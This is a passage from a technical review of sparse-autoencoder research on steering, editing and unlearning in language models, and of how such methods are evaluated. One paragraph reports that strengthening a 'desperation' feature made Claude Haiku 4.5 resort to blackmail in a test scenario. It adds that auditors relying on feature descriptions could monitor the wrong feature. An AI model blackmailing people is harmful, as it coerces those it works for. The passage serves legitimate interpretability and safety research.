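Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow Anthropic's procedure, which has four steps at one layer of the model:

1. Encode the activation x to get the latents z.
2. Compute the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, the part of the activation that the SAE misses.
3. Clamp one latent f, which means setting z_f to a chosen value α and leaving the other latents alone.
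4. Decode the edited latents, add e back, and let the model continue from the result.

They repeat this for every token. Because the decoder is linear, nearly everything cancels, and the new activation is

x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the latent's decoder direction. On most tokens the latent is silent, so z_f is zero and clamping just adds α d_f. The SAE's main contribution is therefore a direction, and it competes with directions that researchers can find in other ways, such as the difference between the average activations of texts with and without a concept. Step 4 keeps the comparison clean. Without the error term, the model would run on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and any damage from that would mix with the effect of steering.

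The three features in a plane show how steering can disturb other features. When the first two were active at strength 1, the latents were ½, ½ and 0. If we clamp the third latent to 2, the new activation is f₁ + f₂ + 2f₃, which equals f₃ because the three directions add up to zero. The first two features are gone, although we didn't change their latents, and encoding the result gives the third latent a value of 1 instead of 2. Directions in a real model overlap far less than these, but researchers also steer with much larger values. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values of α from 100 to 575.

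### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the standard comparison of steering methods, and it also includes a detection task. Its main dataset has 500 concepts for each layer tested. Each concept is paired with a Gemma Scope latent whose automated description matches it, so a poor SAE result can't be due to the lack of a candidate latent.

In the steering task, the model receives ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards an unrelated concept. A language model judges each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

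score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Two responses that Jørgensen and Hansen collected show how it behaves. With an "alcohol" latent clamped, the model correctly answered that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir", then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score is 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" latent clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Its ratings were 2, 0 and 1. The term 1/0 is undefined, but multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by c·i·f gives an equivalent form without it:

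3cif / (if + cf + ci) = 0 / (0 + 2 + 0) = 0

An ordinary average would have been 1. The harmonic mean gives no credit for a response that fails completely on any of the three.

Wu and colleagues reported these scores for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
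| LoReFT | Finetunes a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Finetunes small additions to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for detection and steering | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts one average activation from another | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Uses the latent with the matching description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

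Prompting doesn't involve a layer, so its two scores differ only because each layer has its own concepts. The SAE scored less than a fifth as high as prompting at each layer. It scored clearly below difference-in-means, the simplest other method that adds a single direction, at layer 20, but only 0.018 below it at layer 31. Among the methods ranked below prompting at layer 31, the largest drop in score is from ReFT-r1 to difference-in-means, which, unlike ReFT-r1, isn't trained to steer. In the detection task, supervised methods such as difference-in-means did best and SAEs were again not competitive, consistent with what Kantamneni and colleagues found for probes.

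Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline, because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. This matters for judging whether the SAE found real features, though not to someone who just needs a steered model. A prompt can succeed without anyone knowing how the model represents the concept, so an SAE's worse performance than prompting is weak evidence about the quality of its features.

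SAE-A uses labelled examples to find the latent that detects the concept best, but the last two rows of the table show that this made almost no difference to steering. Either no latent in the dictionary steers well towards these concepts, or how well a latent detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers towards it.

### Latents that detect and latents that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue for the second explanation. They use the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, to list the 20 tokens that the latent would promote most. They then compute two scores from this list.

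The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. It is high when a latent fires on the same words that its direction points to. For the output score, the researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified. They take the best-ranked token on the list, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and compute

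P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score measures how much the intervention raises P. If a latent makes one of its own tokens the model's likely next token, its score is close to that token's probability. The test takes one pass through the model and needs no data about the concept.

A latent at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but an output score of about 0.000005. Amplifying it slightly had no effect, while amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent passed information about the input word to later layers, which predicted what usually follows it. A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". At a moderate strength, it made the model continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a high strength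 the model only repeated "hair".

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. Among 6,800 latents sampled across every layer of two Gemma 2 models, those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. The few latents that scored high on both often had odd effects when used for steering, such as one whose top token was "contact" but which filled the text with "lenses".

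Removing latents with low output scores improved steering. The average number of listed tokens in a 20-token continuation rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 with no filter to between 1.1 and 1.4 with the strictest filter. Removing latents at random had no significant effect. The test is partly circular, because the filter selects latents that promote their listed tokens and the measure then counts those tokens.

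On AxBench, a more independent check, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement on the figures from Wu and colleagues, and the layer 31 score beats that of ReFT-r1. But their unfiltered latents already scored 0.293 and 0.387 at those layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in Wu and colleagues' results. Filtering therefore multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Three-quarters of the apparent gain at layer 31 was present before filtering.

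Arad and colleagues suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge (they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet) could explain the discrepancy. The order of averaging may also have contributed. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as taking the harmonic mean for each response and then averaging, whereas Arad and colleagues first average each rating over five responses. Suppose one response is rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. Both have a harmonic mean of zero, so the average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the score, so comparing these SAE scores with the original baselines favors the SAE.

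Filtering also drops the concepts whose latents fail the test, while the baselines' averages cover all 500 concepts. The result shows that some latents steer well and that a test that takes little compute finds many of them, but it doesn't help someone who wants to steer with one of the dropped concepts.

### A reply that uses labels

Jørgensen and Hansen made the most direct challenge to AxBench in 2026. They suspected that the automated descriptions were at fault, so they replaced them with tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange had chosen for their own posts. For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in a post that activated it, predicted the tag when that share passed a threshold, and scored the predictions with a version of F1 adjusted for how common the tag is. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output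 score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

They also tuned the strength for each pair by testing 20 values of α on 20 instructions, giving 400 steered responses per pair, and used cross-validation to keep the choice of strength separate from the evaluation. They present tuning each pair separately as a change from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all latents. Other researchers who followed the AxBench protocol describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this may be less of a change than it seems.

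The tests covered 11 Stack Exchange forums at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. The method was tuned on seven of the forums at layer 32, while the other four forums and all of layer 17 were held out. On several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score reported by Wu and colleagues. A random sample of 100 latents with their usual automated descriptions did about as badly as in the original benchmark, so the improvement came from the choice of latents and labels. Prompting still did better overall, but steering mostly closed the gap on the concept rating alone. The chosen latents do make the model write about their concepts, and most of the remaining gap is in fluency or in following the instruction.

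Choosing latents with thousands of tagged posts gives up the main advantage of an unsupervised method and makes the SAE another way to turn labels into a direction. The experiment didn't include the natural baseline, a difference-in-means vector computed from the same posts. The LoRA score also comes from different concepts at different layers. Prompting improved with the simpler tags, so LoRA might have improved too.

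The concepts are also ones for which the search had already found a good latent. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with a dictionary and a long list of tags and keep the best matches. Their results show what the best latents can do, but not how often a user's concept will have one. The same method failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different collection of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage" that is less useful in production, and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a label is right.

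One of their findings seems to weaken the case for output scores. Removing that filter made only a modest difference, so latents chosen only because they fired on the right posts mostly steered as well. This may be because of how they measured firing. A latent that fires on many tokens throughout a post about baseball probably tracks the topic, while the "primary" latent tracks a single word. Keeping only the 50 best pairs would also have removed many of the weak latents that an output score would catch.

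More recent methods combine many latents. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, computed how often each latent fires on a target set of texts and built a steering vector that should shift the model towards those rates. The model had to ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as a question about its causes or alternatives. With 100 latents on Gemma-2-9B, steering produced the intended type more often than a prompt did for five of the seven types. Steering rarely outperforms prompting, and it did so here in a narrow setting. Measuring the firing rates took more than 10,000 example texts per question type, and the reported figure for each type is the best over a range of steering strengths.

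*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also recommends looking beyond the top-ranked latents. It reports that latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction steer about as well as those with the highest statistical scores. One concept may therefore be split among several latents, so clamping only one of them would affect only part of the concept.

### Interpretable latents and useful ones

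Researchers often choose between SAEs by scoring how well a language model can describe their latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether these scores predict how well SAEs steer models. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well a judge could predict from descriptions when latents would fire, and how well 100 of its latents steered the model on the AxBench task.

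Kendall's coefficient between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable one also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65 pairs out of 100. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was absent among SAEs that used several hundred latents per token.

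The team then looked for latents that steer well. Its selection method amplifies a latent and measures the change in the model's confidence in its top next token, defined as −log p. For example, if amplification raises the top token's probability from 0.2 to 0.9, this quantity falls from 1.61 to 0.11, which marks the latent as influential. The method doesn't check what the latent promotes, only whether it has a large effect. Even so, it beat the output score on all three models:

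| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an advantage of 52.52%, but this is the difference between two percentage gains over no selection. Relative to the output score, the gains in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which may inflate the results.

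After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the latents that steer best. Their data support a narrower claim, that SAEs with higher average interpretability don't tend to have better top steering latents. Because the interpretability score describes a whole SAE, while the new steering score describes only a few selected latents, the analysis does not show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE steer better than the less interpretable ones.

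An Anthropic research note suggests why descriptions of individual latents mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and found two latents that fired on the word "green", promoted green-related tokens and had similar top examples. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what later layers compute.

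The two latents had different effects because they fed into different later latents. The effective one was connected to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other was connected to latents for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, as web pages do. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A test on one neutral prompt, like the output score, could easily miss a latent that affects only certain questions.

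To see how far this generalises, the team assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, with only one in each group able to change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different kinds of information. Its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 means always ranking the right latent first and guessing gives 0.5. With only top activating examples, the standard description of a latent, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the tokens that each latent promotes improved the score only to 0.446, and adding each latent's downstream connections as well brought it to 0.355. The team presents the work as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample.

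The same problem arises in safety work. Among several latents related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when strengthened. Its downstream connections suggested that it was about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to latents about discussing it. An auditor who relied on the latents' descriptions could have monitored the wrong one.

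### Changing one fact and leaving the rest

Getting a model to mention a topic, such as China, is a loose test of steering, since many directions might do it. Targeted editing is a stricter test because the intervention has to change one thing the model knows without changing related things. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

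Suppose a method identifies a feature as the one for a city's continent. To test this, researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the feature's value with its value in "Tokyo is a large city". The model should answer "Asia". They make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes as intended, the Iso score is the share in which other attributes stay unchanged, and the final score is their average. Because the replacement value comes from a real input, the test avoids the extreme values that steering relies on.

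The table gives results for Llama2-7B, in per cent:

| Method | Use of labels | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | To select components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | To select latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | To learn directions | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over activation coordinates | To learn from interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
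| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | To learn from interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | To learn from interventions on several attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE did better than the other two methods that learn no directions from labels, and on new entities it matched the adversarial probe. DAS did better than the SAE by searching for the directions whose replacement produces the desired answer. It therefore trains directly on the Cause score, and its multi-task version also trains on Iso, while an SAE trains on neither.

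The SAE's result is hard to extend to current SAEs for two reasons. The SAE was small, with 16,384 latents, and was trained on sentences from Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues also passed the edited latents through the decoder without restoring the reconstruction error, so the SAE's score includes damage that the other methods avoid. A perfect score may also be impossible for any method. Even multi-task DAS could not change a city's country without affecting its language, or its latitude without affecting its longitude, which suggests that the model doesn't store these attributes separately.

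Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Each method had to find the part of an activation that carries a given variable in the model's reasoning, such as the letter of the correct answer. The researchers then replaced that part with its value from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should. DAS again did best, and SAE latents did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation, which the paper calls neurons.

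On this benchmark, SAE features did no better than single neurons. This is more damaging for SAEs than losing to DAS, because researchers turned to SAEs when single neurons proved hard to interpret. Hostility towards SAEs does not easily explain the result. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, also worked on *RAVEL* and AxBench, but the *MIB* team included all three researchers who developed the output score. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly frozen random weights did about as well on one editing test as fully trained ones, which is another reason for caution about such tests.

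The leading methods also have limits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark in which entries that used nonlinear functions to locate variables improved substantially on earlier results. DAS looks for a linear subspace, and an SAE latent adds along a single direction, so both may miss variables that the model stores in a more complicated form.

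### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning, which means removing knowledge that a model's developers consider dangerous, would be a valuable use of targeted editing. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried it on two small Gemma models with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. One model answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Guessing alone would get about a quarter of all the questions right, so the researchers kept only the 172 that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options.

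The first experiment used a single latent that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, including the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. The answer changed only when the researchers clamped the latent to a negative value wherever it fired. At around −20, the model gave a wrong option an equally high probability. Its performance on unrelated questions held at clamp values down to −30.

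Zeroing a latent is the most natural way to delete something from a sum of features, so its failure matters. If the latent had been the model's only store of the relevant knowledge, removing its contribution should have been enough. Other latents, or the part of the activation that the SAE misses, probably carried the same information. Setting the latent to a large negative value does more than remove its contribution, since it pushes the activation to values that ordinary text may never produce. Becoming certain of a wrong answer is also different from losing the knowledge. A model that had lost the knowledge should be right in about 6 of the 24 orderings by chance. The modified model was still right in 5, but on other questions and with other latents the number of orderings that flipped ranged from 2 to 24.

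For broader unlearning, Farrell and colleagues chose latents that fired often on hazardous biology text but on less than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. Clamping 10 of them removed about as much hazardous knowledge as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a finetuning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The SAE method hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but it hurt prediction of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues judged that matching finetuning would require better SAEs or better ways of intervening with them. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends clamping latents only where they fire.

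Farrell and colleagues tested what the latents contributed to unlearning by letting the chosen latents decide when to intervene, but pushing activations along the decoder directions of random latents. On Gemma-2-2B, unlearning became much worse, so the specific directions mattered. On the older Gemma-2B, it worked just as well as before, because almost any large push was enough to break the answer. The chosen latents had served only to detect hazardous text in that model, which a linear probe could have done. On both models the knowledge remained in the weights, so the method can only protect a model whose users cannot switch the intervention off.

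## Why good reconstruction does not show that features were recovered

An SAE can perform worse than a probe or a prompt and still have found the variables that the model uses. Researchers long judged whether an SAE had found these variables by how well it reconstructs activations, which is easy to measure. But in tests on artificial data, where the right directions are known, SAEs often reconstruct activations well without finding those directions. Researchers had expected wrong directions to reduce accuracy because an SAE can use only a few latents for each activation.

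### Two different quantities

Explained variance compares activations with their reconstructions. Recovery compares directions instead. For a true feature with direction fᵢ,

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

where dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. A score of 1 means that some latent points exactly along the feature. Korznikov and colleagues treat 0.8 as a match. *SynthSAEBench* uses a stricter version that pairs each latent with at most one feature before averaging the similarities, so that one latent cannot take credit for two features.

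Computing explained variance requires only a model and an SAE. Measuring recovery also requires the true feature directions fᵢ, which nobody knows for a real language model. Researchers therefore either build artificial activations from features they chose or use substitute measures.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them, with strengths near 1. This setup suited SAEs in most ways, because the features were linear and independent, the dictionary had exactly 3,200 latents, and the target L0 was 20.

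In the first version, every feature was active with the same probability, 0.00625. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered only 3, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. All four designs have the same basic encoder and decoder, so each could have represented the correct dictionary, but three of them learned a different one. The researchers suspect that training finds fewer alternative solutions with TopK because it uses a fixed number of latents for every activation.

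A rough calculation shows why a wrong dictionary worsens reconstruction so little here. Suppose an encoder has the true directions and estimates each feature with a dot product. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in size, so 20 active features of strength 1 produce interference of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then have estimates above 1 by chance, twice the number of active features. Even with a perfect dictionary, this encoder would often activate the wrong latents. A wrong dictionary can still reconstruct well because it contains so many directions. The best match for a given vector among 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35, and a search that repeatedly picked the best match for whatever was left could account for most of the vector in 20 steps.

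The second version used more realistic frequencies, from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three each recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The distribution of frequencies explains most of this. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Since the features have similar strengths, these are also roughly their shares of the variance. The other 57%, more than 1,800 features, together account for about 1.4% of the variance, so an SAE can miss all of them with little increase in reconstruction error. A latent that learned a feature active once in 100,000 activations would reduce the error on only ten activations in a million, and it would reduce the total error far more by pointing along some common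 mixture of frequent features. A feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour would be among the rare features that the SAE neglects.

### A larger and less crowded test

*SynthSAEBench* places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and some form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs presumably have fewer latents than the model has features. Interference is much weaker than in the first test. The same calculation gives √(34/768) ≈ 0.21, so almost no inactive feature would appear fully active.

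No design recovered the features perfectly, although the linear representation hypothesis holds here by construction. Failures on real models therefore need not mean that the hypothesis is false. The ranking of designs also depended on the measure. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery despite poor explained variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which replace the encoder with the repeated best-match search described above, had the best explained variance but poor recovery. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit, whose explained variance rose even as its recovery got worse. A stronger search fits the interference between features better, which lowers the loss as much as finding the features does.

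Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on this benchmark and got a different ranking. At 100 active latents, TopK came first, with an average similarity of 0.83 between true features and their nearest latents, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.38. The two groups used different training settings and metrics, so it is still unclear which design is best.

The results cover eight SAEs, four designs at two sparsity levels. Explained variance ranks them in the same order as recovery, except for one swapped pair. But the absolute level of explained variance is misleading. The Matryoshka SAE that scored 0.38 on recovery explained 84% of the variance. Explained variance may therefore be a fair way to compare SAEs with ordinary encoders, but it is a poor measure of how many features any of them has found.

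### Substitutes for real models

For real models, the usual set of substitutes comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. It has eight measures. One is how much of the model's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Four others are automated interpretation, probing with a few latents, editing facts with RAVEL, and unlearning. The remaining three are less familiar:

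- Feature absorption measures how often a latent for a general property, such as "starts with S", fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over the case.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned an unwanted cue, such as gender in a test of profession. It zeroes the latents tied to that cue and checks whether the classifier improves.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents tied to one class and checks that only the probe for that class suffers.

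Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven on reconstruction at low L0, yet they performed best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and interpretability scores but worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

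Synthetic data can partly test whether the substitutes track recovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared the scores of 35 SAEs trained on the synthetic benchmark, on imitations of three SAEBench measures, with their true recovery. (Chanin also worked on both benchmarks.) Probing with one latent did reasonably well, with a rank correlation with recovery of 0.70 on features frequent enough for the SAE to learn. Probing with 16 latents could not distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones, because accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE while average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

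The other two measures, TPP and SCR, did badly. TPP at its usual setting did not correlate with feature recovery. SCR gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the tests zeroed 500 latents, real SAEs scored worse on both measures the longer they trained. Chanin recommends dropping both. This check could not include automated interpretation and RAVEL because they require real text or a real model.

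### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the substitutes from the other side, by asking how well an SAE scores when it can't learn properly. They trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, alongside three handicapped versions:

- In the *Frozen Decoder* version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values. The encoder learns freely.
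- In the *Frozen Encoder* version, the encoder weights keep their random starting values. The thresholds for firing and the decoder learn freely.
- In the *Soft-Frozen Decoder* version, decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder learns freely.

The headline result is that these baselines nearly match full training. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing and 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance. But each figure comes from whichever version did best on that measure. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs, show that no single version does well throughout:

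| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Even the Frozen Decoder used some information about the data, because the researchers drew its random directions to match the covariance of real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly, it explained only 43% of the variance.

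Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions perform equally well. Chanin found that single-latent probing scores vary so much when the same SAE is scored twice that two single scores must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The headline gap of 0.03 is smaller than that, so it could be noise. For automated interpretation the threshold was 0.016, so a gap of 0.03 there is probably real, though small.

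Some of the near-ties come from tests on which a fully trained SAE scores little higher than a baseline with no SAE. The editing score is the average of RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores, so an intervention that did nothing would score 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso, for an average of 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, but still got 0.485 on editing, so we can't learn anything about the features from ties at those layers. The range is also narrow on probing. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 from the plain coordinates of the activation at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, only 0.07 less than from a fully trained SAE.

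Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both versions with restricted decoders have a fully trained encoder, so their good scores on these two measures reflect learning. The relevant control is the Frozen Encoder. It had the lowest probing score in the table, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5.

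### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the strongest baseline, and the argument from it depends on its directions being close to random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that an arbitrary feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. The calculation is right, but it concerns whether a latent can point exactly at the feature, and a latent can learn a great deal without doing so.

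Let w₀ be the random start and f the feature. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so training can choose

w = 0.8 w₀ + 0.6 f

This vector has length one because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with the starting vector is 0.8, which satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature. A soft-frozen latent can therefore point substantially towards any feature while its unconstrained encoder learns exactly when to fire.

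The researchers also tried stricter limits. In the table, the second column follows from the same geometry, and the last row uses uniformly random directions:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a new target | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
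| Fixed at the start | about 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Reconstruction and editing both get worse as the SAE's directions are allowed to move less from their starting points, and the largest drop comes when they cannot move at all. This suggests that the small learned component accounts for much of the performance on both. Korznikov and colleagues instead interpret the directions' stability as a sign of "lazy training", in which the SAE makes tiny adjustments to an essentially random dictionary. They observed that explained variance had already reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had barely moved. The probing results support their interpretation better than the editing results do, because probing performance hardly changes when the directions are constrained.

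The baselines show that good scores don't establish that an SAE recovered a model's features. A direction with a cosine of 0.6 to a feature fails the 0.8 standard, yet SAEs made of such directions edit facts as well as ordinary SAEs do. But the baselines don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues have also narrowed their claim. Their earlier abstract concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, while the revised paper presents the results as a criticism of evaluation methods and explicitly not as a verdict on SAEs.

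### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another control trains the SAE as usual but randomises the language model's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They described 100 latents from each SAE and asked a language model to judge, from each latent's description, whether the tokens that activate it were marked correctly.

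On the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In small models, random weights scored lower than trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a further control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token. Those scores were near chance, so the judge wasn't giving everything a high score.

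A random transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still have structure. Each token enters as the same vector every time, and the network passes that information along. If an input is a sparse sum, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z holds the strengths, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change but their sparse strengths do not. Toy experiments in the same study suggest that the nonlinear steps in real networks also preserve sparsity and may increase it. An SAE can then find latents that each fire on a single token, which are among the easiest to describe.

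Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and randomised models that the interpretability score did not capture. In trained models, latents in later layers were active across a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract things. In randomised models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The result means that an easily described latent may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute, though the researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

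### Averages that hide the busiest latents

Both of these experiments averaged interpretability over latents picked at random, which is the standard method. Smith and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because the average counts a latent that fires on half of all tokens no more than one that fires once in a million. If the frequent latents are the ones nobody can interpret, the average hides the problem. They tried weighting each latent's score sⱼ by its firing frequency pⱼ:

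weighted score = Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ pⱼ

The denominator is the L0, so this is the interpretability of a typical *active* latent.

Suppose that an SAE has 1,000 latents. Of these, 990 fire on one token in 1,000 and score 0.9, while 10 fire on every second token and score 0.5, which is chance. The ordinary average is 0.896. On a typical token, though, about one latent of the first kind is active and five of the second, and the weighted score is

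(0.99 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5) / 5.99 ≈ 0.57

Someone who looked up the active latents for a sentence would mostly find ones that make no sense, despite the excellent average.

Weighting latents by frequency makes the score depend on the text used to measure frequencies, so an SAE can look better on web pages than on conversations. It also gives almost no weight to rare latents, which may be the interesting ones for someone looking for unusual behaviour.

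### What the reconstruction leaves out

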